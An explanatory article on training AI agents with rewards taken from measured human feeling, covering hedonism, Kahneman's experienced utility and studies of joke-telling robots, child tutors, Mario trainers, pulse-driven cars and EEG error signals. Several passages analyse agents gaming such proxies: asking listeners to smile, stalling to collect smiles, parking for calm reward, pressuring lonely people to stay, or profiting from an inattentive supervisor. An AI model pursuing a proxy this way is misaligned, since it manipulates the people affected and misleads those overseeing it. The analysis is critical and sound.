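# Rewarding AI agents with measured human feeling: faces, bodies, words and the experience machine

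## What does it mean to reward an agent with measured human feeling?

A few researchers have built AI agents that are rewarded when people seem to feel good, and others have proposed building them. Such a system detects smiles with a camera, records a heartbeat or brain response with an electrode, or scores the mood of a typed message, and the agent learns to increase the resulting number. The approach draws on two older ideas. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. A reason for using it this way comes from hedonism, the ethical view that a life goes well for a person only in so far as it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard combined the two in the early 2000s, when he proposed human happiness as the reward for machines more intelligent than people.

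### Agent, reward and return

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. It may control a robot that decides whether to tell a joke, or write the replies in a chat window. After each action it receives a reward, a single number, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more frequent. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of robots that learn from interacting with people, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) stress that the designer specifies only the goal, through the reward, and the agent works out how to reach it.

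The agent does not work for the next reward alone. It maximises the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of agents that learn from brain signals, give the standard formula:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from time step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35. An agent with γ near 0 values little beyond the next reward, while one with γ near 1 values all future rewards almost equally. Discounting keeps the sum of endless future rewards finite and allows for uncertainty about the distant future.

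Many agents learn by estimating the return they can expect from each situation and correcting that estimate after every step. Suppose a robot's estimate for its current situation is 2. It tells a joke, receives a reward of 1 for the laugh, and moves to a situation with an estimate of 3. If future reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9, the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the old estimate. The robot therefore raises that estimate and becomes more likely to tell the joke next time, regardless of why the listener laughed.

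### From a joke to a number

A good deal has to happen between the joke and the 1. Every system that rewards an agent with human feeling relies on the same chain:

situation → felt experience → expression → sensor reading → decoder score → reward

The situation includes the joke, the hour, the company and the sort of day the listener has had. The listener feels something, perhaps amusement, and some of it shows in their face, voice, pulse or typed reply. A sensor turns the expression into data, such as pixels or voltages. The decoder, a program that turns a sensor reading or a text into a score for a feeling, might then give the moment 0.8 for "happy". Finally, the designer's rule turns scores into reward, for instance by averaging them over the ten seconds after each joke.

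Poole and Lee describe the middle of the chain for electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the summed electrical activity of many nerve cells. A filtering stage strips noise from the recording, and a trained classifier picks out the response of interest. EEG follows changes in the brain to within milliseconds but locates them poorly, and the response is always mixed with other activity. For a chatbot, the chain needs less hardware because the user's words are already data.

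The designer wants the agent to improve the first two links, but the agent learns only from the last one. How closely the later links follow the feeling is a contested empirical question.

The decoder scores affect, an umbrella term for felt moods and emotions. Psychologists commonly describe affect along two dimensions, valence and arousal, which *Core affect and the psychological construction of emotion* (2003) puts in everyday words as feeling good or bad and feeling energized or enervated. The paper adds that people have no direct access to what causes these states, so someone may credit a robot for a good mood that came from lunch. *There is no happiness in positive affect* places familiar feelings by combining the two dimensions. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, relaxation pleasant and low, distress unpleasant and high, and sluggishness unpleasant and low. *Conscious experience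 and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt arousal is a basic dimension. This matters little for a reward meant to stand for pleasure, which should depend on valence, since an agent rewarded for arousal could do just as well by frightening people.

### Why a hedonist would want it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry distinguishes psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain move people to act, from ethical hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself. A hedonic reward is meant to represent how pleasant people's experience is. The case for using one needs only the ethical claim, and strictly only as it applies to a person's welfare. A 2015 handbook chapter, also titled *Hedonism*, states that narrower version, that only positive experiences are good for a person and only negative experiences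 are bad for them. Pleasure in this literature covers much more than thrills. The encyclopedia's list includes relief, gratitude and tranquillity, and a smile detector would probably miss most of the quieter kinds.

If hedonism is true, friendship, knowledge and achievement matter only through the pleasure they contain or bring. Rewarding an agent for raising pleasure then leaves out nothing of value, while rewarding it for sales, clicks or even the user's own choices relies on a proxy. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives an example of choices that don't reflect feelings. A patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, and the left one shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between the toasters and keeps getting shocked. An agent that learned from his choices would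 have no reason to change anything, whereas one that learned from his gasps would hand him the toaster on the right.

Kahneman and colleagues use the example to separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of living through it. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" to refer to pleasure and pain. Economists later defined it by people's choices instead, partly because they thought nobody could measure pleasure.

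Not every hedonist would be satisfied with a valence score, though. Some philosophers think pleasure is a distinctive feeling, and a score for its strength might capture what they care about. Others think pleasure is directed at something, as when someone delights in the day, and a valence score records the amount of pleasure but not its object. Critics such as Robert Nozick, who proposed the experience machine thought experiment, go further and deny that felt experience is all that matters to people.

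### Edgeworth's machine and Kahneman's sum

The idea of measuring pleasure with an instrument is much older than computers. In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth imagined a hedonimeter, "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". Its needle flickers with the passions, steadies during intellectual work, stays near zero for hours, and occasionally shoots up. A photographic apparatus records the needle's path as a curve on a moving surface, and the area between the curve and the zero line is the quantity of happiness between two moments.

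Edgeworth allowed that the reading from his imagined instrument for measuring pleasure might differ from what the person feels "according to a law of errors". That is reasonable if the instrument is only used for measurement, since random errors tend to cancel out. It is less reassuring when the reading determines an agent's reward, because training then favours anything that raises the reading, including errors.

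Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, revived the project with his colleagues. They build on instant utility, or moment utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels. They would measure it from a person's report at the time or from physiological measurements. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, gives a reason to expect the body to reflect it, which is that the brain constantly evaluates whether things are good or bad, and these evaluations have physiological and behavioural effects. He concedes that good and bad seem to involve separate systems that can be active at the same time, but he still finds it useful to give each moment a single value from good to bad.

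The total utility of an episode is then the sum of its moments, each weighted equally:

U = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

This looks a lot like the agent's return, and would equal it if γ were 1 and the decoder were perfect. Three conditions separate the two.

Discounting can teach an agent to offer things that make a person feel worse overall. Suppose a treat gives 3 units of pleasure now and then 1 unit of displeasure on each of the next four steps. The plain sum is −1, so the treat makes the person feel worse overall. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the return is 3 − 0.8 − 0.64 − 0.51 − 0.41, or about 0.64, and the agent learns to offer the treat. Kahneman and colleagues reject discounting because it favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, which they say include many self-destructive habits.

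The decoder also has to score neutral feeling as zero. The first axiom in their theory is that adding neutral time to an episode leaves its total unchanged. A decoder that gave a blank face 0.1 instead of 0 would break this axiom, and an agent rewarded with that score every second would collect 360 units an hour, before discounting, just by keeping somebody in the room.

The third condition concerns the scale. Plain summing requires equal differences in score to mean equal differences in pleasure. If scores only rank moments, adding them up can mislead. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 might stand for pleasures of 1, 2 and 10. One moment at 3 would then be worth more than four moments at 2, even though the four moments have the higher total score, 8 against 3. Kahneman and colleagues prove that summing still works with a ranking scale if someone first converts the scores with a suitable function, but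 a decoder does not supply that function.

None of this commits Kahneman and colleagues to hedonism, since they say their analysis applies where a separate value judgment has already chosen experienced utility as the thing to evaluate. Kahneman later moved away from the sum of moments. In a 2018 interview with Amir Mandel, he said that satisfaction with their lives as they remember them matters more to people.

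### Why measure the body when one could ask

Questionnaires are cheap and work for many purposes. The first argument against relying on them is that memory can misrepresent an experience. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study at a Toronto hospital in which patients reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the later rating well (a correlation of 0.67). Duration hardly mattered (0.03), although the procedures varied widely in length (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

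*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but milder than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale), although their worst pain (8.0 against 8.1) and average pain were about the same.

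A cold-water experiment isolates the effect better. In one trial, subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 69 per cent of the 32 subjects chose to repeat it.

An agent rewarded by a questionnaire after each session would learn to add mild discomfort at the end to improve its rating. This is not obviously wrong, because patients who had the longer colonoscopy were also somewhat more likely to return for a follow-up, at least after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, and follow-ups catch cancer.

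The colonoscopy studies support measuring feeling in real time, but they do not show that bodily signals are better than reports, because the patients gave the minute-by-minute ratings themselves. The 2003 group did so by moving a marker on a screen with a hand-held device. Memory is also better than these examples suggest. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found that the average of all the moments predicts the later judgment about as well as the peak and end do, while duration has essentially no effect. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) found across 1,889 people that the influence of peaks and endings in everyday life depends partly on how researchers word the question. As a simple fix, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long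 the episode lasted and how it felt on average.

The stronger argument for using bodily signals is practical. An agent that acts once a second for half an hour takes 1,800 actions, and a questionnaire at the end gives one number for all of them. Asking the user after every action would not work. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots give less feedback as they grow bored or tired, and that they praise more than they punish. Facial expressions and tone of voice take no extra effort from the user, and Poole and Lee point out that brain responses arise automatically and even unconsciously. But Akalin and Loutfi note that social signals change slowly, which affects how long the agent needs to learn.

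For 53 patients in the colonoscopy work, an observer in the room, rather than the patient, estimated the discomfort every minute. The peak and end of the observer's estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings with a correlation of 0.71. People can evidently judge another person's pain quite well from the outside, at least when everyone knows its cause. This is encouraging for decoders, though a colonoscopy is an easy case.

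### Signal as lesson, signal as goal

Most of the robots in Akalin and Loutfi's survey use human reactions to learn a task. For example, a robot might set a cup down in the wrong place, see its owner frown, and learn where cups go. Poole and Lee define this kind of feedback as a message about how good or bad the agent's behaviour was. They classify it as explicit, like a button press, implicit, like a facial expression, or intrinsic, meaning a biological signal. One much-used intrinsic signal is the error-related potential, a dip and then a peak in the EEG within about half a second of a person making or noticing a mistake. In all these cases the reaction is evidence about something else, such as where the cup belongs, so the robot no longer needs to observe its owner's reactions once it has learned where cups go.

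A second robot's purpose is to reduce frowns. It may learn to place cups correctly, because misplaced cups cause frowns, but only as a means to that end. The camera must stay on, and the robot also has reason to reduce frowns about the weather or the neighbours. A signal is a hedonic reward only when it is the goal, as it is here. The two robots can have the same camera, decoder and learning algorithm.

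To tell the two designs apart, suppose the owner smiles because a friend has just telephoned, while the cup sits in the wrong place. The designer of the cup robot would treat that smile as a corrupted data point, but the designer of the frown-reducing robot would have no reason to discount it.

The learning algorithm makes no such distinction. If the designer of the cup robot uses the owner's reactions as reward, then during training smiles increase that robot's return too, however they come about. The difference lies in what the designer wants and in what happens after training. Akalin and Loutfi describe systems that use human feedback as advice, correcting the choice of action directly rather than rewarding what the agent did, so a smile in itself adds nothing to the return.

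Many designs reward both measured feeling and other outcomes. A tutoring robot whose reward adds a child's test score to the number of times the child smiles is partly a hedonic agent, and it becomes more of one as its designer gives the smiles more weight.

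## How have robots been rewarded with smiles and laughter?

Between about 2007 and 2020, researchers tried smiles and laughter as signals for robots that told jokes and tutored preschool children, and for simulated agents that learned to grip objects or play a video game. Some of these systems aimed to make people smile, while others used smiles as feedback for learning something else. The clearest example of the first kind is a joke-telling robot from Augsburg University in Germany, whose designers described each step from joke to reward.

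### The joke teller

In *How to shape the humor of a robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) programmed a Reeti, a robot that can pull faces, to entertain one listener at a time and keep their smiles and laughs as frequent as possible. They wanted it to learn each person's sense of humour without asking questions, which would interrupt the performance.

A webcam films the listener, and a microphone in their headphones records sound. Every 0.4 seconds, software uses the last second of video and sound to estimate the probability that the listener is smiling and the probability that they are laughing. The smile estimate comes from SHORE, a commercial face-analysis program. The laughter estimate comes from a classifier trained on recordings of people telling stories to one another, which distinguished laughter from speech with 84 per cent accuracy on people whose voices were not in its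 training data. The designers also used these probabilities as a rough measure of how strong a reaction was, so a broad grin half hidden behind a hand could score lower than a faint smile in full view.

These two scores are the robot's only information about the situation, and together they form what reinforcement learning calls the state. The robot then picks a category of action: a grimace, a sound, one of three kinds of joke, or a grimace combined with a sound or a joke. It draws an item from that category at random. There were 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, which makes 437 pairs of grimace and sound and 2,052 pairs of grimace and joke. The robot learns only about categories so that it doesn't keep repeating its most successful joke.

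For each category the robot keeps two weights, w₁ and w₂, and uses them to estimate the return:

estimate = w₁ × smile score + w₂ × laughter score

Suppose the smile score is 0.6 and the laughter score is 0.2. If one kind of joke has weights of 0.5 and 0.3, its estimate is 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. If grimaces have weights of 0.2 and 0.6, their estimate is 0.24, so the robot prefers the joke. If the joke then goes better than expected and the estimate should have been 0.5, the robot corrects each weight in proportion to the error, 0.14, and to the matching score. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to about 0.508 and 0.303. The robot first tries every category once. After that, it usually picks the category with the highest estimate, but one time in ten it picks at random in case it has missed something better.

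Because the formula has no constant term, every category gets an estimate of zero when both scores are zero, and no weight changes. With a completely unresponsive listener, the robot would have no basis for choosing a category and would learn nothing from the attempt. The smile score probably never reaches exactly zero, but learning would still be slowest with the people who are hardest to amuse.

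The reward is half the average smile score plus half the average laughter score:

R = ½ × mean smile score + ½ × mean laughter score

For a joke, Weber and colleagues averaged the smile and laughter scores from the punchline, which they marked in advance, to the end of the action. For a grimace or a sound, they averaged the scores over the whole action. They left moments without detected laughter out of the laughter average to give laughter more weight. For example, if four seconds follow the punchline, there are ten readings. If the smile score averages 0.6 and the software detects laughter in two readings, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, the laughter average is 0.85 and the reward, the mean of the two averages, is 0.725. If the other eight readings counted as zeros, the laughter average would be 0.17 and the reward 0.385. Because they are left out, one short burst of laughter can produce as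 high a reward as four seconds of laughing.

The fixed window could also lead the robot to credit laughter to the wrong action, because some listeners took a while to understand a joke and laughed only after the next action had begun. Weber and colleagues say this was rare and expect later learning to correct it.

### What 24 students laughed at

Twenty-four students aged 18 to 29 took part in the test. Each had two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose its actions at random. A session took 10 to 15 minutes. Half the students met the learning robot first, and none knew how the two versions differed.

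Over both sessions the learning robot had no reliable advantage. Average rewards differed by about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports a p-value of .022 for this comparison, which would normally count as significant, but the difference and its standard error (0.0157) give a one-sided value of about .22. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since Weber and colleagues describe the result as no effect.

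They then used only the first session to compare the 12 students who had started with the learning robot against the 12 who had started with the random one. The learning robot did better (p = .02), by almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Weber and colleagues attribute the difference to first impressions. Students who began with the learning robot stayed amused when they switched to the random one, while students who began with the random robot never quite warmed to the learning one.

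The students who started with the learning robot may simply have smiled more easily, which would raise their scores in both sessions. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but those ratings don't show how readily they smile. The researchers also decided to drop the second session only after seeing the data. A few months earlier, in *Real-time adaptation of a robotic joke teller based on human social signals*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) had described the learning robot's reward as only slightly higher than the random robot's. The robot may have learned what made people laugh, but the evidence is weak.

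The robot learned to repeat itself. In 88 per cent of the learning sessions it chose the same category at least seven times out of 25, against 17 per cent of the random sessions. Some listeners rated the random robot funnier on certain questions, and Weber and colleagues suspect they liked its variety.

The students' stated preferences also matched the reward poorly. At the end, 54 per cent preferred the robot they had heard last and 25 per cent the one they had heard first. Weber and colleagues' figures imply that about 18 of the 24 had laughed at least as much in the first session as in the second, so at least seven must have preferred a robot that had made them laugh no more than the other. How well a smile or a laugh shows pleasure is a larger question, but even in this small, friendly test the reward could differ from the listener's own verdict.

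### A tutor for preschool children

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear, which played a tablet game with children aged three to five in their classrooms. In the game, a cartoon toucan taught Spanish words. Tega gave hints and, after each task, responded with a display of emotion. It had to learn which display suited each child.

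A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates valence (from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100) from a face. The reward combined the two, after moving valence onto the same scale from 0 to 100:

r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

A child with neutral valence and full engagement would score 80, while a delighted child with engagement of 50 would score 70, so attention counted for more than joy. Kahneman and colleagues' sum requires neutral feeling to score zero, but under this reward a child with neutral valence and no engagement would still score 20. This did little harm because the robot could not lengthen a session.

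The state had 24 possible values, which combined three levels of valence, two of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds and whether the last answer was right. The robot could do nothing or make one of six emotional displays, such as excitement, frustration, a laugh or a yawn. It kept an estimate for each of the 168 pairs of state and action and updated it as it went. At first it mostly mirrored the child's mood.

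The designers saw the child's expression as a means to better Spanish learning, but the reward made that expression the robot's goal. The reward included no term for learning, and the robot received nothing for a correct answer even though it could detect one.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children for a two-month study with up to seven sessions each. They analysed 18, leaving out those who completed fewer than three sessions or did not follow the English instructions. Nine had the learning robot and nine had a robot that kept its starting behaviour. Between the first and last session, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other (p = .025). The standard error was 6 points in each group, so the 7-point rise could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that the children with the learning robot did not lose their good mood as the novelty wore off. The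 groups differed significantly in how much valence changed, but not in valence at either the first or the last session.

Gordon and colleagues used Affdex for both the reward and the measure of success, and they report no separate check on how the children felt. They also report word learning for all the children together, without comparing the groups, so the study cannot show whether happier faces led the children to learn more Spanish.

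The robot's individual behaviours had clearer effects. The children's valence rose after the robot nodded or leaned in with interest, and dropped sharply after it acted sad. Engagement had 60 per cent of the weight in the reward, but it barely changed after any behaviour except a long yawn, which lowered engagement and raised valence. The robot's estimates were still changing after the last session, so it had not settled on a way of treating any child.

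*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier robot similar to this tutor, a chess companion for children. Its reward was the change in a child's estimated valence from before to after it offered support. A preliminary study with 40 children found a positive effect. Rewarding the change gives the robot credit for cheering up a child who is losing, but almost none for playing with one who is already happy.

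### When the face is a lesson

In a simulation that Broekens (2007) describes in *Affect and Learning*, a robot learned a task while a person watched and reacted in front of a camera. Software converted positive expressions into reward and negative ones into punishment, and added both to the task's own reward. The robot learned faster than it did from the task reward alone. According to Li and colleagues, the expressions were so hard to recognise that the method relied on nine stickers on the observer's face.

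In this design, people use their expressions to teach the robot, but because those expressions count as reward, they can also lead it to learn something other than the task. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, each smile is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. A robot that could collect a smile on every step for ever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so it would do better by never finishing. An attentive observer prevents this by no longer smiling when the robot dawdles, so the design works only as long as people smile deliberately.

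In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), the reward came from a person's button presses, not their face. The task was inspired by the way an artificial hand must choose a grip that suits an object. An agent controlling a simulated gripper picked a grip and moved towards the object, and the person pressed a button if they disagreed with the choice. Each press gave a reward of −5 and sent the gripper back to the start. There were no other rewards, so the best possible return was zero.

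The agent used the person's face to predict button presses. A program located 68 points on the face, and the agent used the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth. It learned, for example, that a frown tended to come before a press. The agent used expressions only to make these predictions and got no reward for a smile itself.

Veeriah and colleagues compared this agent with one that saw the grip and the object but not the face. In the hardest test, a new object appeared in each of 15 rounds. Over five runs, the agent that saw the face needed an average of 137.4 button presses, and the other needed 623.6. With only two grips to choose from, the agent without the face did better. All the data came from one trained user, who didn't know which agent was running and had been told to make simple, repeatable expressions.

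The better agent's only input was the person's face, so it could not learn which grip fits which object. It learned to keep switching grips until the person gave an approving look and then to move forward. Unlike the cup robot, this gripper would not work without its user's face, even though it was not rewarded for making anyone smile.

### Mario in a science museum

The largest of these studies used a video game character instead of a robot. Li and colleagues built on TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone in which an agent learns from a person's feedback and ignores the game's score. The agent predicts how much its trainer will approve of each action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. Because people react late, the method spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions, according to how likely each was to have prompted it. The discount factor was zero in this experiment,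 so the agent never planned ahead.

The trainers were 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each had up to 15 minutes to teach Mario to run through a level by pressing one key for good and another for bad, while a camera recorded their face. Li and colleagues told about half the trainers that their expressions would also train the agent. In fact, only the keys had any effect, because reading faces reliably in a busy museum was too difficult. Some trainers also had a leaderboard showing how their family or friends were doing. After exclusions, 498 people remained.

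The researchers then trained a neural network to guess, from two seconds of video around each key press, whether the press was positive or negative. The network therefore learned to predict approval of Mario, not happiness. Random guessing is right about 50 per cent of the time. On people it had never seen, the network was right 66 per cent of the time for trainers who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, 70 per cent for those with only the instruction, 73 per cent for those with only the leaderboard and 78 per cent for those with both. People who believed that their faces mattered moved their mouths more, and competition made nearly the whole face more expressive. Some of the improvement therefore came from performing for the camera, though the leaderboard helped at least as much, and nobody had asked the trainers who had only the leaderboard to exaggerate.

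To test whether an agent could learn from faces alone, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded games and replaced each key press with the network's guess. In three of the four groups, the agent did little better than one trained on random feedback. In the group whose trainers had both the instruction and the leaderboard, it reached a game score of around 10, against about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, simplified to good or bad. Finishing a level is worth 100, so both agents played poorly. The replay also used games that Mario had played under the original feedback, and an agent trained on the guesses would have encountered different situations.

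### Why these agents could do little harm

The joke teller's reward formula would equally reward a machine for giving its listeners laughing gas. The robot was harmless because it could raise its reward only through a short list of actions, and researchers had chosen the actions for the other systems too. The joke teller picked from fewer than ten categories of prepared material. Tega had seven responses, and the gripper could change its grip or move a step. Mario could combine running, jumping and sprinting in 12 ways. None of these agents could touch the person, interfere with the camera or keep someone in the room. With the joke teller's actions, even a perfect learner with unlimited time would at worst tell one sort of joke far too often.

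Other limits also helped protect people. The joke teller had only 25 actions in which to learn about each listener, Tega saw each child for a few minutes at a time, and the Mario agent didn't plan ahead. More data or a better algorithm would remove these limits, but a short list of harmless actions protects people however good the learning gets.

The protection is easy to lose, however. If the designers of the joke teller had added the sentence "Please smile for the camera" to its stock, many listeners would have obliged, just as the museum trainers exaggerated their expressions when they thought it would help. The smile score would have gone up without a joke, and the robot would have learned to ask again. The reward formula does not penalize this, so only the person who writes the list can prevent it, by leaving such sentences out.

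Nobody had to check all 2,052 of the joke-telling robot's pairs of grimace and joke, because an inoffensive joke told with a silly face is still inoffensive. Combining sentences is riskier. A remark about someone's loneliness and an invitation to stay and talk may each be kind, but one after the other they can pressure a person who wanted to leave, when they come from a machine that is rewarded for the listener's smiles.

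## How have heartbeats, skin responses and brain signals been used as reward?

People can easily fake smiles, and the museum visitors who thought their faces affected Mario exaggerated their expressions. A pulse or a brain response is harder to fake, and people who have trouble moving or speaking can provide one too. Researchers have therefore also trained agents on signals from inside the body, mostly in simulated cars and with robot arms. Most of these signals indicate danger or error. A few systems aim for a bodily state, such as calm, attention or a chosen level of fear, but not for pleasure itself.

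### What the sensors record

An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin, usually at a fingertip or an ear, and tracks the changing volume of blood there. Each heartbeat produces a wave in the signal. The timing of the waves gives the heart rate and its variability (how much the gap between beats changes), and their height shows how much blood is reaching the skin. Threats activate the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the "fight or flight" response. The heart speeds up, the gaps between beats vary less, and blood moves from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the waves shrink.

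The same response opens the sweat glands. Damp skin conducts electricity better, so two electrodes on the hand can detect it as a rise in skin conductance. Pupils also widen with arousal, and an eye-tracking camera can measure them if it allows for changes in the light. All these signals follow arousal much more closely than valence, so the pulse quickens both when someone wins a bet and when they nearly fall off a ladder.

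EEG measures the brain's electrical activity, while functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures oxygen in its blood. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead into the front of the brain. Blood with oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood without it, so the device can estimate the amount of each. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, but only after a delay. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) puts this delay at five to seven seconds, and by then a robot will have made many more moves. However, fNIRS locates activity more precisely than EEG and is less affected by the wearer's movement.

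### A car that learns from drivers' nerves

The best-known use of a pulse as reward is McDuff and Kapoor's *Visceral Machines* (2018). Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes, with a pulse sensor on one index finger. Their pulse waves often shrank before anything went wrong. In one recording, the waves began to shrink as the driver swerved around an obstacle, before the car hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled the height of the waves to between 0 and 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the driver's view of the maze. On frames the network had not seen, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19. The error from random guessing was 0.21 higher on average.

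After that, the car needed neither a driver nor a sensor. The network gave each camera frame a score, low for a tight turn beside a wall and higher for a safer view, and the researchers mixed that score into the reward:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, r̃ is the predicted pulse height, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 0.25. Racing past a wall might earn 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for the pulse, which gives 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. Driving at half that speed down the middle might earn 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so the car learns to slow down.

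McDuff and Kapoor tested agents on three tasks: going fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A crash ended the episode and subtracted 10 points. In all three tasks, an agent trained on both parts of the reward learned faster than one trained on the task reward alone, and it learned to avoid crashes sooner. Values of λ around 0.25 worked best. With a low λ, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. One likely reason is that the predicted pulse height is never below zero, so a car can keep adding to its return by parking in a safe spot. A decoder that scores a blank face above zero has the same problem.

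They also tried reducing the pulse's weight in the reward during training. The predicted pulse counted for all of the reward in the first episode, half in the second and 2 per cent by the fiftieth. With this schedule, the car went longer between crashes than with λ fixed at 0.25.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had simply learned how close the nearest wall was by replacing it with a reward based on the exact distance to the wall. The car did worse, and they suggest that the network had also picked up things like the danger of turning at speed. The driving results come from one simulated maze and a network trained on a single driver, the one whose pulse was hardest to predict, although the researchers report similar results with the other drivers.

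Small pulse waves marked the moments when a driver was startled or tense, and the car learned to avoid situations that look like those moments. The reward does not measure pleasure. A driver who loves taking a bend too fast might well produce small waves too, and the car would be penalised for it. A system that maximised a reward for calm in a living person could do so by boring them or sending them to sleep. The simulated car could do neither, because no person was connected to it while it learned.

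### The brain's response to a mistake

In a quick choice task, the error-related potential dips about 80 milliseconds after a mistake, and a larger peak follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds, according to Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*. People involuntarily produce a similar response when they watch a robot do the wrong thing.

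Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this response as a robot's only source of reward. A person wearing an EEG cap sat in front of a robot arm and made a hand gesture of their choice, and the arm moved left, right or forward. If it moved the wrong way, the person's brain registered the error. The software checked two overlapping stretches of EEG for that response and gave the robot a reward of 1 if neither contained it and 0 otherwise. Each gesture led to one movement and one reward, so the robot never had to plan ahead.

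In tests with seven people and 60 movements each, the arm chose correctly 91.9 per cent of the time. The detector caught 87 per cent of the mistakes on average, a figure based on only 34 mistakes in all, and correctly passed 93 per cent of the right moves. It missed about half the mistakes for two of the seven people, but the arm still got around 89 per cent of its moves right with them. This may be partly because the researchers trained the arm before each test on another person's gestures, with simulated, perfect feedback. A trial with one person and no such training also went smoothly.

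This is a signal used as a lesson. Once the arm has learned what the gestures mean, the EEG cap can come off.

This reward treats the absence of a brain response as approval, but the response also weakens when people stop paying attention. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 laboratory studies of people working with robots, in which average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent. In one study, the response shrank as participants did harder mental arithmetic on the side. In another, participants helped a robot explore a virtual maze, and those who got bored in the second half responded less to its wrong turns. A robot rewarded for the absence of error signals would therefore receive more reward as its supervisor's mind wandered, even if it performed no better.

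Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, made the reward gradual instead of all-or-nothing:

reward = 1 − probability of an error response

If the decoder estimates a 30 per cent chance that the person saw an error, the robot gets 0.7. The researchers combined this with rewards for the task and tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and move it past a lemon, a cereal box and other clutter. Late in training the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time. It never succeeded with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions, and it succeeded 54 per cent of the time with a detailed reward written by hand. Kim, Shin and Lee call the 39 per cent comparable to the 54 per cent. Success varied so much between runs that the gap is hard to interpret.

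They also say that the brain signals steered the arm towards paths people prefer, such as keeping well clear of objects. That is much harder to accept, because the experiment replayed EEG from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different, real robot. None of the 12 people was watching the simulated arm, so the recordings can't show how anyone felt about its route past the cereal box.

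How well the agent learns depends on how much weight the brain signal gets. Of the three weights Kim, Shin and Lee tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the largest worked best. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found that the gain depended on the weight, in tests with a seven-jointed robot arm reaching past obstacles. For every person whose signals the researchers used, the arm learned faster with the best weight than with a sparse reward.

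### NEURO-LOOP and the slower signal

For the fNIRS work, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues first recorded a dataset from 25 people wearing the headband, who either watched a simulated agent or controlled it themselves. In the robot task, an arm had to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. When people were watching, the arm moved well at first, then the software made it either carry the cube smoothly to the wrong spot or jerk about and drop it. The researchers then trained decoders to tell good actions from bad ones using the blood signal alone.

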